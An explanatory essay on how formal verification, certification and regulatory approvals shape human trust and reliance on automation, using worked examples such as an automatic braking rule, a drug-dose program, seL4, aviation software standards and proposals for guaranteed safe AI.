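# How proofs and certificates affect reliance on automation

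## What a guarantee states and what calibrated reliance means

Automation is technology that does part of a person's work by selecting information, making a decision or controlling a process. Much of it comes with a guarantee, which is a statement by the developer or a third party, such as a regulator, that the system meets a stated requirement. The guarantee may rest on a mathematical proof, a series of tests or an audit of how engineers built the system, but the user often sees only the word "verified", "certified" or "approved". Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long asked how people decide when to depend on automation. Guarantees ought to help with that decision, but whether they do is an empirical question.

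Suppose a driver buys a car that brakes by itself when something blocks the road, and the dealer says the braking system is "formally verified". The driver must decide how closely to watch the road. The dealer's claim is some evidence for that decision, but how much depends on what was proved and about which part of the car.

### What a proof contains

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property for every input the stated assumptions allow. A simplified version of the braking system illustrates the model, the property and the assumptions.

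The property to prove is that the car never reaches a stationary obstacle while still moving. The model includes only the car's distance d to the obstacle, its speed v, and brakes that slow it at a constant rate b. The controller's only rule is to start braking while v² is still no greater than 2bd. During braking, d shrinks at the rate v and v shrinks at the rate b, so v² − 2bd changes at the rate −2bv + 2bv, which is zero. Since v² − 2bd was zero or less when braking began, it remains so. Hence d is always at least v²/2b, and a car that is still moving has not reached the obstacle. The proof covers every combination of speed and distance, which no programme of road tests could do.

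The assumptions are that the obstacle stays put, that the distance reading is correct, and that the brakes deliver the deceleration b at once. Suppose b is 8 metres per second squared, which is reasonable for a dry road. At 20 metres per second, the controller may wait until the obstacle is 25 metres away before braking. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only half of b, the same car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 50 kilometres an hour. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the wet road because its assumption about the brakes fails there.

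Proofs about real systems have the same parts. ACAS X advises pilots how to avoid colliding with other aircraft. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues) identifies the geometric configurations of two aircraft in which this advice is safe, given a precise set of assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that earlier analyses of ACAS X and the older system TCAS severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limited what they guaranteed in real encounters. The stationary obstacle in the toy example is the same sort of restriction.

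The best-documented case in software is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may touch. seL4's developers explain in ordinary language that, on certain processor types, they have proved that the compiled code does what its abstract specification describes and nothing more, and that it protects data from unauthorised change and disclosure. They also warn that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Their page *What the Proofs Assume* identifies the assumptions as the place where faults can still occur, but argues that an explicit list of assumptions is far less to check than many thousands of lines of code. That seems right for an engineer who reads the list, but the driver with the new car has no such list to read.

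### Verified components and verified systems

A verified component is a part of a larger system that is covered by a proof, while the rest of the system is not. In the car, the proof covers the rule for when to brake but not the camera that measures the distance. If the camera misses a parked lorry, the rule receives no obstacle as input, so the car does not brake even though the rule is working correctly.

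Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, rejects several inferences that users of seL4 might draw. Downloading seL4 does not by itself give anyone a verified kernel, because the proofs hold only for particular configurations. Building on a verified configuration does not make the whole system verified either, since its designers still have to set it up correctly and verify the other critical parts. "Verified" also does not mean free of bugs. The guarantee covers only specific properties, parts, conditions and a specific software version. Within that scope, seL4's proofs still rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows and memory leaks, which testing usually cannot do.

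### What certificates and approvals attest

Certification is a third party's finding that a product, or the process that made it, meets a written standard. A product certificate means that someone examined the product itself. A process certificate records that the makers planned, reviewed, tested and documented their work as the standard requires, which is indirect evidence about the product. Careful work tends to leave fewer faults, but a team can follow every procedure and still build the wrong thing.

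Assurance for airborne software rests mostly on how the software is developed. According to *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, the standard DO-178C sets objectives for the software life cycle, describes activities that meet them, and specifies the evidence that shows a developer has met them. Developers must satisfy a higher software level when a failure would have more severe consequences. The FAA accepts compliance with DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that the software in an aircraft or its equipment meets the airworthiness rules. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European regulator, EASA, takes the same position and allows alternatives that ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

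Developers who use proofs also apply DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. RTCA, which publishes the core standard, explains in *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* that supplements add to, modify or delete parts of that standard. The FAA does not let anyone use a supplement alone. A proof made under DO-333 therefore counts as evidence towards particular objectives, but it does not make the aircraft's certificate a proof that the aircraft is safe. Developers who modify previously approved software must analyse what the change affects and verify accordingly, so approval does not automatically carry over to later versions.

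Who certifies a road vehicle depends on the country. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer's certification is a guarantee made without a third party's finding. The European Union and many countries outside it use type approval, in which a public authority approves a vehicle or system type after tests against the regulations, and the manufacturer must then build every unit to match. An approval of an automated driving system also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

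The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, distinguishes clearance from approval. Clearance usually means that the agency has found a device substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Approval, which the agency requires for most devices in the highest risk class, means that it has found reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Neither means that a diagnostic program reads any particular scan correctly, though patients may think so.

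### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Computer scientists have tended to treat all these statements as ways of earning trust. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, groups "certified" and "verified and validated" with explanations and transparency as assurances, and defines an assurance as a property or behaviour of an AI agent that raises or lowers its user's trust. The definition does not require accuracy, so a label that makes people trust a bad system also counts as an assurance.

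Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them in a situation of uncertainty and risk. Reliance is what the person does, such as using the system, following its advice, or leaving it unchecked. In *Trust in Automation*, an influential review, Lee and See (2004) describe a sequence from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and then behaviour, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. They argue that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

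Attitude and behaviour are linked, but fairly loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Overreliance means following a system that is wrong or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring a system that is right. In Lee and See's example, a group of paper mill operators put the benefits of automation at risk by rejecting automated controllers.

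### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a system and how well it performs. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They add two concepts because a person's trust can be about right on average but too high in some cases and too low in others.

Resolution is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose a driver tries two braking systems, one that stops for 99 obstacles in 100 and one that stops for 70, and rates them 5.2 and 5.0 on a seven-point trust scale. The ratings are in the right order, but a large difference in capability has produced a tiny difference in trust. A driver who acted on those ratings would watch the road about equally closely in both cars.

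Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or moment. A person with high functional specificity trusts different functions of a system to different degrees, while someone with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole system. With temporal specificity, trust rises and falls with the system's capability from one situation to the next. A driver needs functional specificity to see that the proof covers only the braking rule, and temporal specificity to see that it no longer applied once the rain began.

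Low functional specificity does harm when a guarantee covers only part of the car. If the guarantee covered the whole car, it would do little harm, because the same high trust would suit every part. If the braking rule is perfect but the camera misses one obstacle in 50, the car will fail to brake for at least one obstacle in 50. A driver who thinks of the car as a single thing and hears "verified" may be as nearly certain of the camera as of the braking rule. This is over-reading, taking a guarantee to cover more than it states. A driver with high functional specificity would stop worrying that the car might brake too late for an obstacle it has detected, but would keep looking for obstacles it has not detected.

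People can often trust one part of a system more than another without being able to rely on the parts separately. Even a driver who trusts the braking rule because of a proof, but doubts the camera, must still watch the road, so the proof saves hardly any attention. How much reliance a partial guarantee warrants depends on how often failures come from outside its scope, and a driver can't learn that rate from the word "verified".

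Lee and See also divide the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). A proof mostly gives information about process. The driver learns about performance from months in the car, and the two kinds of information can support different levels of trust.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to bring people's trust into line with a system's abilities. Sixteen used the same established questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, and some others used a single question. Many of the scales distinguish between trust in a system's performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analysed the three separately.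 This is a loss for the study of guarantees, because a certificate might raise one kind of trust without changing the others.

The survey also criticizes the usual test of calibration, which checks whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. People can pass that test and still overtrust both systems.

Other researchers measure trust by observing what people do. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had participants inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone, choosing automatic or manual inspection at each checkpoint. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad, and the researchers designed the images so that manual inspection would succeed more than 75% of the time on average. Choosing automatic inspection in bad weather therefore counted as over-trust, because manual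 inspection was more likely to succeed. The method needs no questionnaire, but the experimenter has to know both success rates. It also infers trust from a choice that may have other motives, and Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people sometimes hand over a task only to reduce their workload.

For aids that give advice, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that has since become common. The person answers a question, sees the aid's answer, and then answers again. Cases in which the two agreed at the start drop out, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person followed. The remaining cases yield two fractions:

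- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the aid right, the share in which the person switched to the aid's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the aid wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose a radiographer answers many yes-or-no questions with an aid. In 20 cases, the radiographer's first answer is wrong and the aid's is right, and the radiographer switches to the aid's answer in 14 of them. Relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70. In 10 other cases, the radiographer's first answer is right and the aid's is wrong, and the radiographer keeps the first answer in 4 of them. Relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40.

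Despite a relative AI reliance of 0.70, the radiographer did not discriminate much between good and bad advice, switching in 70% of the cases where switching was right and in 60% of the cases where it was wrong. The final answer was right in 18 of the 30 disagreements, compared with 10 if the radiographer had worked alone and 20 if the radiographer had always followed the aid. To do better than always following the aid at the same relative AI reliance, the radiographer would need a relative self-reliance above 0.60. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results where person and aid together outperform either alone.

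Now suppose the hospital labels the aid as verified without changing it, and the radiographer's trust rating rises from 4 to 5.5 out of 7. Suppose also that the extra trust makes the radiographer switch to the aid's answer in nine out of ten disagreements, whether or not the aid is right.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers if the aid is right in 20 of 30 disagreements | Right answers if the aid is right in 10 of 30 |
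|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 0.70 | 0.40 | 18 | 15 |
| After the label | 0.90 | 0.10 | 19 | 11 |

The label helps slightly with the better aid and does considerable damage with the worse one, yet trust rises by the same amount in both columns. If a study reported only that rise, readers could not tell whether the label had helped or done harm, so Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that compared levels of trust without defining what the system could do.

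Experiments on explanations, which developers also offer as a reason to trust a system, show trust and reliance coming apart in practice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with an AI adviser. Half saw only its verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. Trust ratings were practically the same in both groups, 4.45 without the explanations and 4.40 with them. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without and 38.87% with, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly differed. A trust questionnaire would have missed the effect altogether. (The reviews were a selection on which the adviser was right only half the time, so the percentages are no guide to how people treat a good adviser.)

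People can also appear to judge advice better when they are only following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice, and people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper cautions against taking the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

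The field has been moving towards objective measures of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that used such measures and found that ten measured relative AI reliance and nine measured relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, so the review provides little evidence about experts. The measures also require the person to give a first answer before seeing the advice, which suits a radiographer better than a driver, because drivers don't record a decision to brake and then consult the car. For automation that acts continuously, researchers have to measure other behaviour, such as how often people check the system and how quickly they take over when it fails.

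## How much reliance a guarantee justifies and why people may misjudge it

Measures of reliance record how people use an aid. To tell whether a guarantee has helped, researchers also need to know how much people should change their behaviour when they learn of it. They can work this out with a short calculation for a proof with a known scope.

### The failure rate to expect after a proof

Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate drug doses, and the program gives a wrong dose 10 times in 10,000. Six of these errors are mistakes in the calculation. In the other four, the program has picked up a wrong body weight from the patient's record. The developer then releases a version with a proof that it always calculates the specified dose from the weight it receives. A nurse is 95% confident that the proof's assumptions hold, and if they don't, calculation errors return at the old rate. The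 nurse should now expect

6 × 0.05 + 4 = 4.3 wrong doses in 10,000.

A nurse who ignores the proof still expects 10, while one who reads too much into it expects none. The second estimate is slightly closer to the truth here, but acting on it has worse consequences.

More generally, suppose an aid used to fail N times, a proof covers a share s of those failures, and the user's confidence in the proof's assumptions is q. The user should then expect N(1 − sq) failures. In the example, raising q from 0.95 to 1 would only reduce the expected errors from 4.3 to 4, while extending the proof to cover two of the four weight errors would reduce them to 2.4. So a user who is already fairly sure that a proof is sound gains more by asking what it covers than by asking how certain it is, although a phrase like "mathematically proved" mostly conveys certainty.

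The figure of 0.95 can describe two situations. In one, the proof assumes a standard drug concentration, but the hospital stocks a different one on 5% of days. A nurse can read the concentration on the vial and recalculate on those days. In the other, there is a 5% chance that the engineers specified the wrong formula. The true rate is then either 4 or 10, and the nurse can't tell which until a calculation error turns up. The average is 4.3 in both situations, but the nurse can see the problem in time to act only in the first.

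How much reliance a spot check justifies depends partly on how many claims it covers. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reader who must decide how far to trust an AI-generated document after a verifier has checked a random sample of its claims. In its example, a document contains 40 claims, 2 of them false, and the verifier accurately checks 5. The chance of missing both false claims is 35/40 × 34/39, or about 76%. A reader who initially thought the document equally likely to contain no false claims or two should therefore be only about 57% confident that it contains none after it passes.

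### When to keep checking

A check is worth making when it is expected to save more than it costs. Suppose the nurse can recalculate the dose, which catches every calculation error, or compare the weight with the patient's chart, which catches every weight error. Each check takes time worth one euro, and a wrong dose costs the hospital 5,000 euros on average.

Before the proof, both checks are worth their cost. Over 10,000 doses, each costs 10,000 euros, while recalculation avoids losses of 30,000 euros and the weight check avoids losses of 20,000. After the proof, recalculation avoids losses of only 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 euros, so the nurse should drop it. The weight check still avoids losses of 20,000 euros.

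| Checks the nurse keeps after the proof | Cost of checks (euros) | Expected losses (euros) | Total per 10,000 doses (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, ignoring the proof | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Weight only | 10,000 | 1,500 | 11,500 |
| Neither, over-reading the proof | 0 | 21,500 | 21,500 |

Selective checking saves 8,500 euros, but a nurse who drops both checks ends up 1,500 euros worse off than if there had been no proof. If a wrong dose cost more than about 33,000 euros, even the small remaining chance of a calculation error would justify recalculating, and the nurse would be right to keep doing both checks.

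The same may be true when a single check covers both kinds of failure, as when the driver watches the road. If checking each dose costs one euro and catches every failure, the checks still prevent 21,500 euros of losses after the proof and cost 10,000 euros in total.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) recommends that organisations using papers written by AI research agents rely on the claims an automated checker can certify, provided the underlying experiment is sound, and send the rest to human reviewers. The checker tests whether a number in a paper came from the experimental run to which the paper attributes it. In a held-out sample, it could certify 23% of claims, with a precision above 90%. Most of the claims it could not certify turned out to be traceable, so treating them as false would have wasted good work. But a precision of 90% still allows one certified claim in ten to be wrong, which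 may be acceptable in a literature summary but hardly for a drug dose.

### A channel that may be perfect

Engineers face a similar problem when the monitor is a second machine. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

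Two such channels usually fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities suggests, because a demand that is hard for one channel tends to be hard for the other. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair will usually fail more than once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that the two numbers can be multiplied if one of them is instead the probability that a channel is imperfect.

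Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, so knowing it would not change the probability that A fails on this demand. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

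That argument takes p_A and p_B as known. In practice assessors only have beliefs about them, and one mistake, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, could make both channels worse at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that such a common fault exists, and assume pessimistically that the system is then certain to fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates when there is no common fault. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. A weak claim about B, that there is a 99% chance it is perfect, has made the system 50 times better than A alone.

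Much stronger claims about the channels add little. If P_A and P_B both fall to 10⁻⁴, their product shrinks by a factor of 1,000, but the bound only drops from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁵, because C stays the same. The four weight errors limit the value of the dose program's proof in the same way. Littlewood and Povyakalo treated the assessors' uncertainty differently in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise their approach as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. That is a strong claim, but the remaining 15% is a lot of doubt for a reactor.

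Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues stress in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that the simple product applies only in special cases where B is simple enough to be possibly perfect. A proof does not establish perfection in this sense, because B can match a mistaken specification and still suffer a critical failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, even when the evidence includes formal verification.

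An American Airlines flight in 1997 illustrates the trouble with specifications. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the cockpit displays went blank for a while as the pilots tried to recover. The monitor had worked as its designers required, so a proof of its correctness would not have helped.

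### When the human monitor relaxes

Littlewood and Rushby's bound does not apply to a system whose second channel is a person, because no assessor could claim that a nurse or driver is possibly perfect. The same cases may also be hard for both people and machines, as when fog hides an obstacle from both the camera and the driver. Finally, a person who hears that an aid is verified may watch it less closely, whereas a reactor's software performs the same whatever engineers prove about the hard-wired system beside it.

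Less careful checking can cancel the benefit of a proof. Suppose a pharmacist reviews the doses and catches 90% of errors, whatever their kind. Before the proof, one wrong dose per 10,000 reaches a patient. Afterwards, 0.43 per 10,000 do if the pharmacist stays as vigilant. If the pharmacist relaxes and catches only 80%, the figure rises to 0.86, and three-quarters of the gain is lost. At about 77%, the gain disappears. At 50%, 2.15 wrong doses per 10,000 get through, more than twice as many as before the proof.

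The break-even point depends on how good the monitor was before the proof. The proof cuts the program's errors by a factor of about 2.3, so it does harm if the share of errors the pharmacist misses rises by more than that factor. For a pharmacist who used to catch 99% of errors, the proof does harm if that rate falls below about 97.7%. A drop that small would be hard to notice, and most studies would have too few participants or cases to detect it.

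The harm comes from relaxing every check, including those for errors the proof doesn't cover. A pharmacist who stops looking for calculation errors but still catches nine in ten weight errors lets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 wrong doses through, which is still fewer than before. Some relaxation is reasonable, since attention has other uses and a hospital may prefer to take part of the benefit in time saved. But a person who doesn't know what the proof covers can't tell which checks to relax.

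### Guarantees as signals

To explain why people might misjudge a guarantee, economists would look first at who gives it and what it costs them. In signalling theory, which Michael Spence developed in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees, a signal is informative when it is cheaper or easier for good senders to produce than for bad ones. On this view, people can reasonably trust a demanding certificate even if they understand nothing about its contents, because it is hard to get one for a poor product. Buyers who know that a certifier is lax should trust its certificates less.

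If a certificate is voluntary and easy to get, the sellers who want it most may be those with something to hide, a problem called adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman tested for this by comparing certifications from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy practices, with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots examined websites. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reported that, among more than 500,000 popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A visitor who knew these figures should have been slightly warier of a site with TRUSTe's seal.

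Edelman partly blamed incentives, arguing that certifiers are unlikely to set tough rules when they earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away. Edelman contrasted TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a rival scheme with somewhat stricter requirements. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both accounts can be true, because TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy and informed choice about personal data, and visitors could still regret using a site that met them. The study's publicity disclosed that Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Nearly 95% of the certified sites had no bad mark, and because the study is about who applied for the seal, it does not show that certification made any site worse.

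Adverse selection matters less for aircraft because certification is compulsory, so dubious manufacturers can't use voluntary certification to look respectable. It could matter a good deal for AI products whose developers choose whether to seek a certificate, and from whom. A proof is harder to fake than a privacy seal because nobody can prove a false theorem, but a weak developer can still prove a true theorem about an unimportant property.

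### Labels as shortcuts

In signalling theory, people make sensible inferences from what they know about the certifier. In the elaboration likelihood model, however, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people weigh a message's arguments only when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so (the central route). Otherwise, they respond to surface features such as the source's apparent expertise (the peripheral route). Attitudes formed by the peripheral route tend to be weaker, fade sooner and predict behaviour less well.

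An engineer who reads the list of assumptions behind seL4 is judging the claim by its content (the central route), so their trust should depend on the proof's scope. For a car buyer, "formally verified" works more like a famous brand name, and it should raise trust by about the same amount whether the proof covers 60% of failures or 6%. Researchers can test that prediction by keeping the label constant and varying the scope. A fuller explanation should help only readers who can follow it and care enough to try. Higher stakes may motivate readers to try, even if they lack the knowledge to follow it.

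The model also allows for a label that raises trust ratings while hardly changing what people do. A peripheral attitude is weak, so it may not influence a decision when money or health is at stake.

### Whether people notice and use a guarantee

Both theories assume that the guarantee has reached the user. The trustworthiness assessment model that Schlicker, Baum and colleagues present in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* starts earlier, with how people get information about a system. People cannot observe directly how trustworthy a system is, so they infer it from cues, such as an accuracy figure, a colleague's remark, the look of the interface or a certification label. The accuracy of the inference depends on four things: whether the cue is relevant to the system's real trustworthiness, whether it is available to the person, whether the person detects it, and whether they give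 it the right weight.

A guarantee can fail at any of these points. The dose program's proof is relevant to calculation errors but not to wrong weights. If the developer mentions it only in a technical report, it is effectively unavailable to the nurse. If it appears in small print on a login screen, the nurse may not detect it, or may see it and think it covers the weights too. A finding that a label has no effect can therefore have several explanations. For instance, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found almost no effect on trust or investment, but its participants may have overlooked the guarantee, misunderstood it or judged it unimportant.

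Schlicker and colleagues add that trustworthiness depends on the user's own standards. A novice may do better with a diagnostic system that is 85% accurate, while an expert may reasonably demand 95%. The same system can also perform differently for users with the same standard. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both want melanoma classified with 90% accuracy, a system that achieves 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets the standard only for the first patient. Both could see a single certificate for the whole system, but it would mislead the patient with dark skin.

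Certificates are also secondary cues in the model, meaning that they come from someone else's assessment rather than from the system itself. A designer tests the system and reports its accuracy, a certifier relies partly on that report and issues a label, a manager buys the system because of the label, and an employee trusts it because the manager seems to. This saves everyone work, but each person judges by their own standards and passes on only part of what they know. If the designer omits a weakness, the certifier may never learn of it, and the employee sees only a label, whose standard may differ from their own. The model thus predicts that people will read too much into certificates even when nobody lies or is careless. It is a conceptual model assembled from earlier findings, and it doesn't estimate how much accuracy is lost at each step.

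### Thresholds and first failures

Trust varies by degrees, but many decisions about reliance are all-or-nothing, such as whether the nurse checks the weight. The level of trust at which a person stops checking is a trust tipping point, and we can use the checking rule to work out where it should be. If a check costs one euro and an error costs 5,000, the nurse should stop checking weights only if the expected rate of weight errors is below 2 in 10,000.

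The true rate is 4. If a "verified" label leads the nurse to believe it is 3, the nurse keeps checking and the mistaken belief does no harm, but if the label leads the nurse to believe it is 1.9, the nurse stops checking. On this account, labels should have no effect on many people and a large effect on those who were already near the threshold, so the average change on a trust questionnaire would not describe either group well. The same label might also, on this account, matter for a tedious check and make no difference to a quick one.

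After a system fails, having a guarantee may reduce people's trust in it. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon first developed expectancy violation theory to explain how people react when others stand too close or too far away. According to the theory, behaviour has a stronger effect when it departs from what someone expected. Applied to automation, the theory predicts that a system with a guarantee will lose more trust after an error than the same system without one, and perhaps end up less trusted.

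Some loss of trust is justified after an error, and how much depends on the kind of error. If the dose program makes a calculation error, the proof's assumptions must have failed, at least on that occasion. A nurse who suspects that the specification is wrong should immediately raise the expected error rate from 4.3 back to 10 in 10,000. A weight error is no evidence against the proof, which never covered weights, so a nurse who already expected four such errors in 10,000 has little to revise. But a nurse who expected no errors will probably conclude from either kind that the guarantee was worthless. Reading too much into a guarantee can therefore make people rely on the program too much before the first error and too little after it.

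Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that could make this worse. People seem to give more weight to errors that occur early in their use of a system, and lay people's impressions depend more on a few personal experiences than on large-scale testing. If the program makes 4.3 errors in 10,000 uses, someone who uses it 1,000 times has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one. Most users would keep relying on it too much for a long time, while a minority who saw an error early would give up on it.

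### Whether people have to understand a proof

Some researchers doubt that proofs in their present form can earn public trust. Salehi Fathabadi argues in *The Trust-Safety Divide* that almost nobody except specialists can understand them. A railway operator does not read temporal logic, a notation for stating how a system must behave over time, and a hospital administrator cannot interpret a formal refinement. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a train control system proven never to cause a collision under specified track conditions. Operators who don't know why the system makes particular decisions may still distrust it and override it, which would reduce safety.

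*Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2026) uses the term "certification theatre" for systems that satisfy formal requirements without addressing people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability. As a remedy, it proposes participatory verification, in which the people affected by a system help to choose the properties and challenge the assumptions. One of the paper's specifications requires that whenever a user receives evidence about a system, the user's trust eventually adapts to it appropriately. "Eventually" sets no deadline in this logic, so a nurse who kept over-trusting the dose program for ten years before adjusting would still satisfy the formula.

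Both are position papers without experiments, and the later one describes its case study of autonomous vehicles as purely illustrative. The earlier paper cites a survey in which only 44% of people worldwide felt comfortable with businesses using AI. The survey is weak evidence about proofs, since hardly any of the AI that people encounter in business comes with a proof.

A good reply to the central argument is that people constantly rely on things they don't understand. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Open-Box Fallacy* against those who would not deploy AI until someone can explain its inner workings. Societies license surgeons without a theory of how they think, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. A nurse could likewise rely on a proof that a trusted body has read.

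That seems right, but it moves the problem to the institutions. Konrad and colleagues insist that formal checks are decisive only within their formal system, and that authorisation should apply to a particular use and be followed by monitoring. They cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents for FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective study of performance after release. If nobody monitors the results, the comparison with surgeons is weaker than it looks. Even a fully trusted institution has to tell the nurse that the proof does not cover weights. Salehi Fathabadi's proposal could help here, because nurses who had helped to choose the properties might have asked about weights at the start.

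### Who chooses what to verify

A developer who decides which property to verify has reason to choose an easy one. Suppose the six calculation errors in the example were mostly small and cost 100 euros each, while the four weight errors led to serious overdoses and cost 10,000 euros each. The developer could truthfully advertise that the proof excludes 60% of the errors, but the proof would reduce the expected losses by 1.4%, from 40,600 euros to 40,030.

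Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, make a related argument about cryptographic and statistical methods for checking AI developers' claims. These methods are meant for outsiders who can't inspect a company's models or data, often because the company cites trade secrets, privacy or security. To use them, researchers must first turn a messy governance problem into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues argue that this translation rests on shared, unexamined assumptions and involves systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, leading the public to trust a process that does not deserve it.

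Supporters of such methods can answer that vague promises are worse. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that outsiders have little to hold a company to when it departs from its published principles, whereas they can hold it to a precise claim that evidence can support or refute. Critics can at least point out how little a precise claim covers. If the developer had promised only a "safe" program, the hospital could not have calculated the 1.4%.

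Another answer is to design the checks with cheating in mind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a level of assurance at which the conclusions would hold even if the company took every opportunity to cut corners and deceive the auditors. It also proposes that auditors reconsider their findings after a set validity period. These measures would deal with many loopholes and with guarantees that outlast the software version they describe. But they would not settle which claims are worth checking, so that part of the criticism stands. As long as the developer alone makes that choice, even an honest and well-executed verification can leave most of the harm outside its scope.

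### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plans for proofs concern advanced AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

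The calculation for the dose program applies here too. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a disaster in a given year to one in a million if the world model is adequate, and the probability is one in 100 if it is inadequate. An operator who is 99% confident that the model is adequate should expect a probability of about one in 10,000, a hundred times the proved limit. Tightening the proof to one in a billion would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 1% chance that the model is wrong. Like the weight errors, harms that nobody thought to include in the specification add risk that the proof does not limit.

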